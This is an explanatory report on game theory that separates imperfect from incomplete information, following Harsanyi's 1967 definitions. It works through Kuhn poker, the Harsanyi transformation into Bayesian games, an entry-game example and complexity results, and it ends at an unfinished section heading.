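# Imperfect and incomplete information in games: Harsanyi's distinction and learning without known rules

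## What is the difference between imperfect and incomplete information?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers, called players, affect one another's results. Game theorists distinguish two kinds of ignorance a player can have when making a choice. A player with *imperfect information* knows the rules but does not know everything that has happened so far in the game. A player with *incomplete information* does not fully know the rules.

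*Game Theory 2024*, a lecture course at the University of Amsterdam (Endriss, 2024), gives everyday examples of imperfect and incomplete information. The board game Battleship has imperfect information because you know how large the enemy fleet is and what sinks a ship, but not where your opponent has put the ships. Haggling over a price involves incomplete information because you hear every offer but do not know the lowest sum the seller would accept, and so do not know what a deal is worth to them.

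In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), John Harsanyi distinguished imperfect from incomplete information in the way game theorists still do. The distinction matters in practice because a player who knows the rules of a game can work out how to play it by calculation alone, before meeting the opponent, while a player who does not know the rules lacks the information to do so.

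### What counts as a rule

Game theorists use "rules" in a broad sense that covers who the players are, what each can do and observe, the probabilities of chance events, and each player's payoff from each outcome. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, and it need not match the prize money.

Bonanno (2015), in an open-access textbook, illustrates this with the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she should steal. If she likes an even division best and would rather Steven had the money than nobody, she should split whatever he does. Bonanno therefore calls the table of prizes a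 "game-frame" and reserves the word "game" for a frame together with the players' preferences. Contestants who know the rules perfectly may still not know which game they are in, because they may not know each other's preferences.

### Trees and information sets

Theorists usually write the rules of a game as a tree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines each branching point, or node, as a position in the game together with the whole history that led to it. The branches are the available moves. At some nodes, chance determines the move with stated probabilities. Every path ends in a payoff for each player.

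A player cannot always tell which node the game has reached. The nodes a player cannot tell apart on their turn form an *information set*. Endriss points out that all nodes in the set must offer the same moves, because otherwise the player could use the available moves to tell some of them apart.

In the smallest example in Garrido-Merchán, chance flips a fair coin, a single player picks left or right, and a pick that matches the coin scores 1. If the player sees the coin, each of the two nodes is its own information set, and the player can score 1 every time. If the player does not see it, both nodes are in the same information set, so the player must choose the same way at both, and the average score is 0.5 whatever the player's strategy. A player who does not see the coin still knows the rules, including that the coin is fair.

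A game has *perfect information* when every information set contains just one node, so that whoever moves knows all earlier moves, including chance moves. Chess and Go qualify. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), contrasts them with poker, where players hold cards that others cannot see. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information, because the players move at the same time. Theorists represent this by letting one player go first and putting the other player's nodes into one information set. Information is also imperfect when players forget their own moves. In a one-player example from Endriss, Ann must choose the same action twice but forgets her first choice before she makes the second.

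A *strategy*, called a policy in learning research, is a rule that gives a player's action, or probabilities over actions, at each of that player's information sets. It is defined on information sets rather than nodes because a player can't plan to act differently in two positions that look identical to them.

### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn described a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, which later authors usually call jack, queen and king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws a card, and nobody sees the third. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second player also checks or bets one chip. If both check, the higher card wins the other player's ante. A player who faces a bet either folds and loses the ante, or calls by matching the bet, and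 then the higher card wins two chips from the other player.

There are six possible deals and five ways the betting can go, so there are thirty possible plays. The tree has 24 nodes at which a player must decide. A player who holds the queen, for example, knows that the opponent has the jack or the king but not which, so the 24 nodes pair up into twelve information sets, six for each player. The first player has one for each card at the start and one for each card after checking and then facing a bet. The second player has one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet.

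A player has two actions at each of six information sets, which gives 2⁶ = 64 strategies that involve no randomness. Kuhn counted only 27 for the first player, because someone who opens with a bet never reaches the later decision. Most strategies are plainly bad because they call with the jack, which cannot win, or fold the king, which cannot lose. The interesting choices are whether to bluff with the jack and whether to call with the queen.

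Kuhn found that the second player has exactly one best strategy. After a check, the second player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three. Against a bet, the second player calls with the queen one time in three. At this bluffing rate, a first player who has checked with a queen and now faces a bet does equally well by calling or folding. The opponent is as likely to hold the jack as the king but bets the jack only a third as often, so three in four of these bets come from the king. Calling therefore loses two chips three times in four and wins two chips once in four, an average loss of one chip, and folding also loses one chip. If the second player bluffed more often, calling would be better, and if less often, folding would be better.

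The first player has a whole family of best strategies. In the simplest, the first player always checks, folds the jack to a bet, calls with the king, and calls with the queen one time in three. Played against the second player's best strategy, it gives these average results:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
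| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The six results add up to −1/3, and since each deal comes up one time in six, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The concept is named after John Nash, who treated it generally in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). Kuhn poker is also a *zero-sum* game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. The survey *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines the *value* of a zero-sum game as the amount that the first player can be sure of receiving at least and the second can be sure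 of paying at most. The value of Kuhn poker is −1/18, so the first player can limit their average loss to 1/18 against any opponent but cannot do better against one who plays an equilibrium strategy.

Everything in this calculation came from the rules. The first player doesn't learn the second player's card before deciding, but knows that the pack holds three cards, that all deals are equally likely and that a bet costs one chip. The chance of three in four follows from those facts. With imperfect information, a player can always assign probabilities to what is hidden once the strategies are given.

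### Harsanyi's definition

Until 1967, game theory dealt almost entirely with players who were well informed in this sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed complete information throughout their founding book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They allowed for rules that keep certain facts from certain players, but remarked in a footnote that this kind of ignorance is better called imperfect information than incomplete information. They rejected other kinds of ignorance as too vague to use, and doubted that incomplete information mattered as much in economics as people supposed.

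Harsanyi credits the terms "complete" and "incomplete" information to von Neumann and Morgenstern, but he disagreed with them about the importance of incomplete information. He called its neglect "a major analytical deficiency of existing game theory", because people in economic, political and military conflicts so often do not know some important part of the game they are playing. In his definition, a game has incomplete information when some or all of the players "lack full information about the 'rules' of the game". For example, a player may not know another player's payoffs, or even their own. They may also not know what resources and strategies the others have, or how much the others know.

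Harsanyi then added a footnote distinguishing incomplete information from the older subject of imperfect information. By convention, he wrote, "complete" and "incomplete" refer to what the players know about the rules, while "perfect" and "imperfect" refer to what they know about earlier moves, whether made by other players, themselves, or chance. He noted that theorists had written a great deal about imperfect information and very little about incomplete information.

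Later writers define complete information using *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A game has complete information when its rules are common knowledge among the players. This is stricter than requiring each player to know the rules, and the difference matters in card games.

### Four versions of one game

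A game can have imperfect information, incomplete information, both, or neither. Small changes to Kuhn poker produce all four combinations.

| | Rules are common knowledge | Some player is unsure of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Players see every card and move** | Kuhn poker with the cards face up | Cards face up, but one player does not know what a bet pays |
| **Something stays hidden** | Ordinary Kuhn poker | Buttons to press, with no rules given |

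If the cards are face up and the rules stay the same, the game has perfect and complete information. The player with the lower card never bets and folds to any bet, so the player with the higher card wins one chip every time. Each player holds the higher card in three of the six deals, so the value of the game is zero. In the ordinary game, where information is imperfect but complete, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip on average because the cards are hidden.

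Now suppose the cards are face up, but the second player does not know whether a called bet goes to the higher card, as usual, or to the lower one, as in "lowball" poker. The first player shows a king and bets, and the second player shows a queen. Information is perfect because both players can see every card and move, yet the second player still cannot tell whether to call. Folding loses one chip. Calling loses two chips under the usual rule and wins two under the lowball rule, so it is better only if the probability of the lowball rule is more than one in four. In ordinary Kuhn poker, the pack and the deal determine the probabilities of the cards. Here nothing in the game determines the probability of the rule, so the second player has to rely on a belief formed outside the game.

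The same table shows why the definition requires common knowledge. Suppose both players know that a called bet goes to the higher card, but the first player suspects that the second has the rule backwards. The first player has a jack and the second a king, both face up. Checking loses one chip. Betting loses two chips if the second player understands the rule and calls, but wins one chip if the second player folds, thinking that the king would lose. Betting is therefore better if the chance of a misunderstanding is more than one in three. If both players knew the rule and knew that the other knew it, nobody would bet a jack into a visible king. So the game has incomplete information even though neither player doubts what a bet pays.

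In the last combination, information is both imperfect and incomplete. A person sits at a screen with two buttons, presses one, sometimes presses again, and after each round sees a number such as −1 or +2. The person does not know that a program is dealing Kuhn poker and that someone else is playing the second hand. Information is imperfect because the cards are hidden, and incomplete because the person at the screen does not know the rules, or even that there are cards. The game is still worth −1/18 to the first player, but that figure is of no use to someone who cannot list the information sets at which a strategy must specify an action, or who does not know that an opponent exists.

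Some games with both imperfect and incomplete information are milder. An example is Kuhn poker with hidden cards, where the first player does not know whether a bet is one chip or two. Kuhn solved both games. When the bet is two chips, twice the ante, the first player should never bluff and never call with the queen, and the game's value to the first player rises from −1/18 to zero. With one-chip bets, the second player could exploit a first player who never called with the queen by bluffing with every jack. The first player therefore cannot look up a best strategy, because one number in the rules is unknown.

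### Not knowing what the opponent will do

Not knowing what an opponent will do is often confused with imperfect or incomplete information. Chess has perfect information, and it also has complete information when both players know the rules and want to win, but neither knows what the other will play next. Players choose their strategies within the rules, so a strategy is not itself a rule. Harsanyi makes this distinction too. His players assign probabilities to the unknown facts of the game, and he treats separately whatever depends on their own choices of strategy. Game theory usually handles those choices with the concept of equilibrium.

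*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026), which tests language models on repeated games and an enlarged Kuhn poker, deliberately uses "incomplete information" broadly, to include uncertainty about how the opponent behaves. It notes that Harsanyi's sense is narrower. The broad sense is reasonable for a paper about reading opponents, but it means that nearly every game against a stranger has incomplete information, even chess, and the term no longer refers specifically to doubt about the rules.

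### Why people mix up the terms

Endriss asks his students whether poker is a game of imperfect or incomplete information, and by the definitions it is a game of imperfect information. The deal is a move by chance, and the Wikipedia article *Perfect information* lists the starting hands among the events a player must know about for information to be perfect. A player who cannot see an opponent's hand therefore does not know the outcome of an earlier move, although the rules specify exactly how the cards are dealt. A real poker game may also have incomplete information if a player does not know whether an opponent is playing to win or to be sociable, but that uncertainty comes from the people playing rather than from poker itself.

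Many AI papers nevertheless use "incomplete" for games of imperfect information. In the influential *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, a method that improves a strategy separately at each information set. They used it on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with as many as 10¹² states, but the players knew the rules of these games. Artman, Di and Perkins (2026), in *IFlowNets*, test a newer method on Kuhn poker under the heading of "incomplete information" and, a few lines later, describe the same game as an imperfect-information one. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), on learning to exploit weak poker players, uses only "imperfect". Endriss's lecture carefully separates the terms at the start, but a later slide says "incomplete-information games" where the subject is imperfect information.

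Writers who use "incomplete information" for games with hidden cards need another term for games whose rules the players must find out. *Combining Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Information Gain to Solve Extensive Games* (2021), for example, uses "unknown environments".

Textbooks, by contrast, define incomplete information too narrowly. *Bayesian Games*, lecture slides from Ohio State University, follows the textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in calling uncertainty about payoffs incomplete information and uncertainty about previous actions imperfect information. These definitions classify poker correctly, but they leave out a player who does not know what moves exist or who else is playing. The narrowing probably goes back to Harsanyi, who defined incomplete information broadly and then argued that every case can be restated as ignorance of some player's payoffs.

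The deepest reason people confuse the two terms is Harsanyi's own main result, that an analyst can convert a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information. *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017), a paper on the mathematical structure of games, even drops the distinction, on the ground that both kinds of ignorance amount to a state that the players cannot observe. This is reasonable for a theorist who already has the converted game written down, but the distinction is still worth keeping for a player who doesn't know the rules and so has no such game.

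Engineers use their own terms for the same distinction. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) equates imperfect information with "partial observability" and incomplete information with "model uncertainty". A defender may be unable to see which machines an intruder has reached, which is partial observability, or may be wrong about how the network and the intruder work, which is model uncertainty. Garrido-Merchán describes the distinction as ignorance about the state versus ignorance about the game itself.

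The rest of this report uses both terms as Harsanyi's footnote defines them. "Imperfect information" means that some player, when it is time to move, does not know every earlier move. "Incomplete information" means that the rules, which include the payoffs, are not common knowledge. Poker with a known pack and known stakes is therefore a game of imperfect and complete information, even if a paper about it has "incomplete information" in its title.

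## How did Harsanyi turn ignorance of the rules into a hidden chance move?

A player who does not know a rule can still assign probabilities to what it might be. The second player did this in the face-up version of Kuhn poker, where a called bet might go to the higher card or to the lower. But whether the first player should bet depends on how likely the second player is to call, and so on what the second player believes about the rule. The second player, seeing a bet, may in turn consider what the first player thought that belief was. Harsanyi thought this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" was the basic reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress by 1967.

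### Beliefs about beliefs

Harsanyi's example is two firms that compete on price. Each firm knows its own costs and financial resources but not the other's, so it cannot work out the other's profit at any pair of prices. In other words, neither firm knows the other's *payoff function*, the rule that gives a player's payoff for every combination of strategies.

Firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's payoff function to be, which Harsanyi calls a first-order expectation. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's payoff function to be (a second-order expectation), on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 expects (third-order), and so on without end. With more players, each order also contains more expectations. In a game of ten players, each needs nine first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones.

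A first-order expectation is a probability distribution over payoff functions, a second-order expectation is a distribution over first-order expectations, and so on. Robert Aumann had already shown how to define these objects rigorously, but Harsanyi thought that any model that included them explicitly would be extremely cumbersome, so he looked for a way to avoid writing them down.

For the two firms, Harsanyi imagined four chance moves that happen before either firm sets a price. Two, e₁ and e₂, determine each firm's costs and financial resources. The other two, f₁ and f₂, determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint probability distribution of all four moves, but firm 1 sees only the results of e₁ and f₁, and firm 2 sees only those of e₂ and f₂.

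A small numerical case makes it clear what happens to the regress. Leave out f₁ and f₂, and suppose that each firm's costs are either low or high, with probabilities that both firms know:

| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has low costs** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Firm 1 has high costs** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If firm 1 has low costs, only the top row is possible, so it gives probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 to firm 2 having low costs too. If firm 1 has high costs, that probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Firm 2's beliefs come from the columns in the same way. It gives probability 0.75 to firm 1 having low costs if its own costs are low, and 1/3 if they are high.

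At the second order, a low-cost firm 1 believes there is a 0.6 probability that firm 2 puts the chance that firm 1 has low costs at 0.75, and a 0.4 probability that firm 2 puts it at 1/3. At the third order, a low-cost firm 2 believes there is a 0.75 probability that firm 1 holds the pair of opinions just described, and a 0.25 probability that firm 1 holds the opinions of a high-cost firm. The four numbers in the table determine the expectations at every order, so nobody needs to work through them one by one.

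### Turning every unknown into an unknown payoff

To make this work for games in general, Harsanyi first reduced players' ignorance of the rules to ignorance of payoff functions. Players may not know what physical outcome a combination of strategies produces, or how much somebody values an outcome. A payoff function combines the two, so not knowing either one means not knowing a payoff function.

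Players may also not know which strategies each player has. Harsanyi handled this by giving each player every strategy that anyone thinks the player might have. If the player actually lacks one of these strategies, the analyst assigns it a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. In the theory, this is equivalent to the player not having the strategy.

Harsanyi gives the example of an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has, and this ignorance can be described in two ways. If a strategy is "fire half the guns", the army knows the enemy can do it but not how much damage it would cause. If a strategy is "fire 200 guns", the army knows how much damage it would cause but not whether the enemy can do it.

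Ignorance about what another player knows can also be reduced to an unknown payoff. Suppose a general does not know whether the enemy has learned of a bridge's collapse. Only an enemy who has learned of it can plan to do one thing if the bridge stands and another if it has fallen. So the general is unsure whether the enemy has a certain strategy, and Harsanyi had already reduced that kind of uncertainty to an unknown payoff.

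### Averaging out what nobody knows

Harsanyi next sorted the unknown facts behind the payoffs by who knows them. The vector (a list of numbers) aᵢ contains the facts that player i knows and some other player does not, such as firm 1's costs. The vector a₀ contains the facts that no player knows, such as next year's demand for the product. Player i's payoff is then

Uᵢ(s; a₀, a₁, …, aₙ),

where s stands for the strategies of all n players.

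A player's strategy can depend only on what that player knows, and no player knows a₀. Harsanyi therefore replaced player i's payoff with its average over a₀, weighted by player i's own probabilities, which removed a₀ from the game.

Suppose that in the face-up poker game, neither player knows whether the higher or the lower card wins a called bet, and both assign probability q to the lower card winning. The player with the higher card then wins two chips with probability 1 − q and loses two with probability q, for an average gain of 2 − 4q. If q is 1/4, the average gain is one chip, so the analyst can replace the uncertain rule with a definite one under which the player with the higher card wins one chip on a called bet.

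The players can assign different probabilities to a₀. If the first player, who has the king, puts q at 0.1 and the second puts it at 0.4, the first expects to win 1.6 chips from a called bet while the second expects to lose 0.4. The averaged game is then no longer zero-sum, although every chip one player loses still goes to the other.

Averaging over the possible rules loses nothing if the players meet only once, but if they play repeatedly, it leaves out the fact that the result of a called bet could show them which rule is in force.

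### Types

Players also have private beliefs. Firm 2 may not know how well informed firm 1 is, for example. Harsanyi put the features of player i's beliefs that other players do not know into another vector, bᵢ, and joined the two private vectors into one:

cᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ).

Harsanyi called cᵢ an "information vector" because it contains everything that player i knows and the others may not, and an "attribute vector" because it describes the player's costs, resources, tastes and opinions. Each possible value of cᵢ is a *type* of player i. Players know their own type but in general not anyone else's. A type covers more than payoffs, so a low-cost firm that has seen its rival's accounts is a different type from an equally efficient firm that has not.

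An analyst can now describe any game with incomplete information by four sets of ingredients:

- the strategies Sᵢ open to each player
- the possible types Cᵢ of each player
- a payoff function Vᵢ(s; c) for each player, where c = (c₁, …, cₙ) lists everyone's type
- beliefs Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ), the probability that player i, when of type cᵢ, gives to the other players having the types c₋ᵢ

Everyone knows these functions, and only the players' actual types remain hidden. Harsanyi specified that he was describing the game from one player's standpoint, using the functions that this player believes everybody knows. Another player might describe the same situation differently, and the analysis would then apply only to the first player's choice.

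### One distribution behind all the beliefs

So far the probabilities are only the players' opinions, and each player has a separate function Rᵢ. The central step in the construction replaces these functions with a single distribution R∗(c₁, …, cₙ) over everyone's types, which game theorists now call the *common prior*. Every player knows it, and in the new game it gives the actual probabilities of a chance move's outcomes.

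For the new game to match the old one, each player must hold the same beliefs in both. Harsanyi therefore required that, for every player i and every type cᵢ,

Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) = R∗(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ).

The right-hand side is the probability that someone who starts from R∗ would assign to c₋ᵢ after learning only that player i has type cᵢ. It equals R∗(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) divided by the total probability of type cᵢ, the same calculation that gave 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the low-cost firm. Harsanyi calls beliefs that meet this condition *consistent*.

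The condition rules out some sets of beliefs that look sensible one at a time. In the example of the two firms, a low-cost firm 1 gives odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, that firm 2 has low costs. A high-cost firm 1 gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, so the first odds are six times the second. Firm 2's odds that firm 1 has low costs are 3 if its own costs are low and 0.5 if they are high, which is also a ratio of six. The two ratios must be equal because, for any table of four joint probabilities, both equal the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other, here (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.1).

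Now suppose that a high-cost firm 2 thinks firm 1 equally likely to have low or high costs. Its odds become 1, and firm 2's ratio falls to 3 while firm 1's is still 6. No joint distribution can produce both ratios, so no chance move with known odds can represent these firms' beliefs. Harsanyi extended his theory to such inconsistent games in the third part of his paper. Whether players should be expected to share a prior at all has long been disputed. When a suitable R∗ exists, he found that it is essentially unique, meaning that if there are two, it makes no difference which one the analyst uses.

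### The equivalent game

With R∗ in place, the new game runs as follows.

1. Chance draws a type for every player from R∗.
2. Each player learns their own type and nothing about the others'.
3. The players choose their strategies.
4. Each player i receives Vᵢ(s; c).

Every player knows the rules, including R∗ and the payoff functions, so information is complete. But players do not know the outcomes of the chance moves that fixed the other players' types, so information is imperfect. A rival's costs are now hidden in the same way as an opponent's card in Kuhn poker. This change from incomplete to imperfect information is called the *Harsanyi transformation*.

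Harsanyi called the two games "Bayes-equivalent" and claimed that a player should act the same way in both. He presented this as a postulate, not a theorem. It follows from the assumption that players are Bayesian, meaning that they assign probabilities to whatever they do not know and maximise their average payoff under those probabilities. Such a player treats a personal probability of 0.6 exactly like known odds of 0.6. A person who is more cautious when the odds are a guess than when they are known would have reason to play the two games differently.

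As Bonanno points out, the transformed game also no longer shows which game the players are really in. Suppose firm 1 has high costs. In the original situation a low-cost firm 1 does not exist, but in the transformed game both types are branches of the same tree, and a strategy for firm 1 must specify what each would do. Firm 1 needs the full strategy too, because it has to predict firm 2's price, which depends on what a low-cost firm 1 would have charged.

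### Players drawn from populations

Harsanyi offered a second interpretation of the same mathematics. A lottery picks firm 1 and firm 2 from a large population of possible firms with different costs, resources and knowledge, rather than chance assigning costs to two fixed firms. A type is then a class of firms in this population, and R∗ gives the chance of each pairing of types.

Harsanyi regarded this as a rough model of how such situations come about. Some process in the economy has put these two firms in the same market, and R∗ describes that process as it would look to an outside observer who knows everything the players know in common but none of their private facts. The lottery need not pick the two firms independently. In the numerical example, 50% of firms 1 and 40% of firms 2 have low costs, so independent picks would pair two low-cost firms 20% of the time. In the table, such pairs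 occur 30% of the time, perhaps because efficient firms tend to enter the same markets.

The population story does not meet the formal definition of a game, which requires the players to be fixed before any chance move. The version with chance moves meets the definition, but it relies on the odd assumption that each firm exists for a moment before it has any costs.

Reinhard Selten, a German economist who discussed the paper with Harsanyi, suggested a version that avoids this, in which every type is a separate player. Each player chooses a strategy, then a lottery picks one type for each role to be active, and the rest receive nothing. A game between a firm with two possible types and a firm with one becomes a game with three players. Harsanyi argued that all these versions lead to the same play, and noted that Selten's also works when the players' beliefs are inconsistent.

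### Bayesian games and their equilibria

Harsanyi called the transformed game a *Bayesian game*, a name still in use. In modern notation, Garrido-Merchán defines it as a set of players; for each player i, a set of actions Aᵢ, a finite set of types Θᵢ, and a payoff function uᵢ(a, θ) that depends on everyone's actions and types; and a common prior p over all combinations of types. The symbols θ, p and u correspond to Harsanyi's c, R∗ and V.

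Each type of a player is one information set, so a strategy σᵢ sets player i's action, or probabilities over actions, type by type.

Constructing the game was only part of the answer, because Harsanyi still had to say what counts as good play in it. A *Bayes–Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every type that can occur does best against the others, given what that type believes. Formally, for every player i and every type θᵢ with positive probability, σᵢ(θᵢ) must maximise

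Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)

over the player's own actions aᵢ. The sum runs over all combinations θ₋ᵢ of the other players' types, and if the others randomise, the payoff inside it is an average over their actions.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria of the transformed game correspond exactly to the Bayesian equilibria of the original game. A player's average payoff over the whole game is the sum of the payoffs of the player's types, each weighted by that type's probability. Each type chooses its action separately, so a player can raise the total if and only if some type with positive probability can do better. Bonanno remarks that Bayes–Nash equilibria are just Nash equilibria, and that the word "Bayesian" is only a hint that the game represents a situation of incomplete information.

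### An entry game

A worked example from Garrido-Merchán has one uncertain fact and two players. A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market. The firm already there, the incumbent, responds to entry by fighting (with a price war, say) or by accommodating the newcomer. The entrant is either strong or weak. It knows which, but the incumbent does not. Each cell gives the entrant's payoff and then the incumbent's:

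| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong entrant** | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Weak entrant** | −2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 4 |

The incumbent gains from fighting a weak entrant and loses from fighting a strong one. Without the transformation, the analysis stops there because the incumbent does not know which row of the table applies.

The transformation adds an opening chance move that makes the entrant strong with probability 0.6, and both firms know this figure. The entrant has two information sets, one for each type, and so four strategies without randomness: always enter, enter only if strong, enter only if weak, and never enter. The incumbent has a single information set with two nodes, "a strong firm has entered" and "a weak firm has entered", so it must respond to both in the same way. That leaves eight combinations of strategies, with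 these average payoffs:

| Entrant's strategy | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Always enter** | −0.2, 0.2 | 2.6, 1.0 |
| **Enter only if strong** | 0.6, 1.0 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| **Enter only if weak** | −0.8, 3.2 | 0.8, 2.8 |
| **Never enter** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

The expected payoffs for "always enter" against "fights", for example, are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 for the entrant and 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 for the incumbent.

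A strong entrant always enters, since it earns 1 or 3 by entering and nothing by staying out. A weak entrant should enter only if it expects the incumbent to accommodate. If both types enter, the incumbent averages 0.2 by fighting and 1.0 by accommodating, so it accommodates, which makes entry worthwhile for the weak type. "Always enter" and "accommodate" are best responses to each other, and none of the other seven strategy combinations is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, a strong entrant earns 3, a weak one earns 2, and the incumbent averages 1.

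From its own type, the weak entrant knows only that it would lose 2 in a fight. It enters because it also knows that the incumbent puts the chance of a strong entrant at 0.6 and, with this belief, will not risk a fight.

If the chance of a strong entrant is μ instead of 0.6, and both types enter, the incumbent gets −μ + 2(1 − μ) = 2 − 3μ on average from fighting and 1 from accommodating. Fighting is better when μ is below 1/3, and then there is no equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. If the incumbent accommodates, both types enter and it would do better to fight, but if it fights, only strong entrants enter and it would do better to accommodate.

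In equilibrium, both firms then randomise, as in Kuhn poker, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Take μ = 0.2, and let the weak type enter with probability w. Fighting instead of accommodating lowers the incumbent's payoff by 2 against a strong entrant and raises it by 1 against a weak one. The incumbent is indifferent when 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × w × 1, so w is one half. The weak entrant gets −2 from entering if the incumbent fights, 2 from entering if it accommodates, and 0 from staying out, so the incumbent must fight half the time.

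Under these strategies, the potential entrant is strong and enters with probability 0.2, and is weak and enters with probability 0.4. A firm that has entered is therefore strong with probability 1/3, compared with 1/5 for all potential entrants. Weak firms stay out just often enough to raise this probability to the threshold of 1/3, where the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and not fighting.

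The effect of hidden information is clear from a comparison with the same game without it. If the incumbent knew the entrant's type, it would accommodate a strong entrant and fight a weak one, so a weak entrant would stay out.

| Chance of a strong entrant | Can the incumbent see the type? | Strong entrant earns | Weak entrant earns | Incumbent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
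| 0.6 | No | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | No | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |

When strong entrants are common, weak ones can pass as strong, which lowers the incumbent's payoff. When strong entrants are rare, a strong firm loses a third of its payoff because the incumbent may mistake it for a weak one. The two cases have the same payoffs for each outcome and differ only in the prior probability that an entrant is strong. Before 1967, that prior was not part of the description of a game.

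### How hard the transformed games are to solve

The entry game has eight combinations to check, but in larger games it matters whether a computer can find the best strategies in a reasonable time. Games of Harsanyi's kind might seem easier than imperfect-information games in general, because everything hidden comes from one draw at the start. In most card games, by contrast, new cards can come up in the middle, and in some games players also make moves that others cannot see.

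Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2024), in *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information*, studied games in which chance picks one of several "worlds" from a common prior and each player can tell only some of the worlds apart. Everything after that is public, with no further chance moves. The available moves are the same in every world, and only the payoffs differ. By Harsanyi's definitions, these are games of complete but imperfect information, since the players know the prior. Li and colleagues call them games of incomplete information because they think of the worlds as the different games the players might be in.

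They asked how hard it is to compute the highest average payoff that one side can guarantee in a zero-sum game. The answer depends on whether a side is a single player or a team whose members know different things, and on whether players may randomise. In the table, "polynomial" means the computing time grows moderately with the size of the game. No known method is fast in every case for any "NP-complete" problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

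| Who plays | Without randomising | With randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Two single players, each with something hidden from them | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| A team with divided knowledge against a fully informed player | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Two teams, both with divided knowledge | Believed harder than NP-complete | Believed harder than NP-complete |

Games with hidden moves and chance events throughout fall into the same classes, so restricting a game to a single hidden draw at the start makes the problem no easier in any of these cases.

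One of their proofs uses a classic NP-complete problem, finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line. Chance picks a line in the network and shows it only to player A. Player A names a point, and player B hears it and guesses the line. Player A wins if the point lies on the line and player B guesses wrong.

Without randomising, player A must decide in advance which end of each line to name. When player B hears a point, B can guess one of the lines for which A would have named it, so A loses on exactly one line for each different point in the plan. In a network of four lines that all meet at a hub, A should always name the hub, which loses on one line in four. In general, the best plan uses the fewest points that touch every line, so a quick way to find it would also quickly solve the network problem. This difficulty goes away if A can randomise, as the table's first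 row shows.

For teams, the difficulty remains even without an opponent. One such game uses a logical formula made of several clauses. Each clause lists three statements, specifies true or false for each, and is satisfied if at least one statement has its specified value. Chance picks a clause and shows it to one teammate, who names one of its statements. The other teammate hears the statement but doesn't see the clause, and must say "true" or "false". The team wins if the answer satisfies the clause. It can win every time only if a single assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is another standard NP-complete problem.

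Li and colleagues also explain why allowing only public moves is no real restriction. Suppose two teammates each receive a secret random bit, 0 or 1, and then each publicly announce a bit. Each adds the two bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and the team wins only if the teammates' sums match. To be sure of winning, they must agree on a sum beforehand and each announce the bit that produces it. An opponent who hears the announcements learns nothing about the sum, because the opponent doesn't know the secret bits. The team has therefore made a hidden choice using only public moves, which Li and colleagues show is possible for choices between two options, leaving larger hidden choices open.

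They also note that a hidden opening draw can replace much of the later chance in a game. If a game has a fixed number of dice rolls at fixed moments, all the rolls can be made at the start and revealed later. The play of the cards in bridge fits their format directly, with one side acting as a single player and the other as a team of two who cannot see each other's hands.

These results assume the player already has the transformed game written out, with every world, every payoff and the prior. A single player who can randomise can compute a best strategy in time polynomial in the length of that description, but the description can be enormous because it needs an entry for each combination of types that the players consider possible.

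## Can every uncertainty about the rules be treated as a type?

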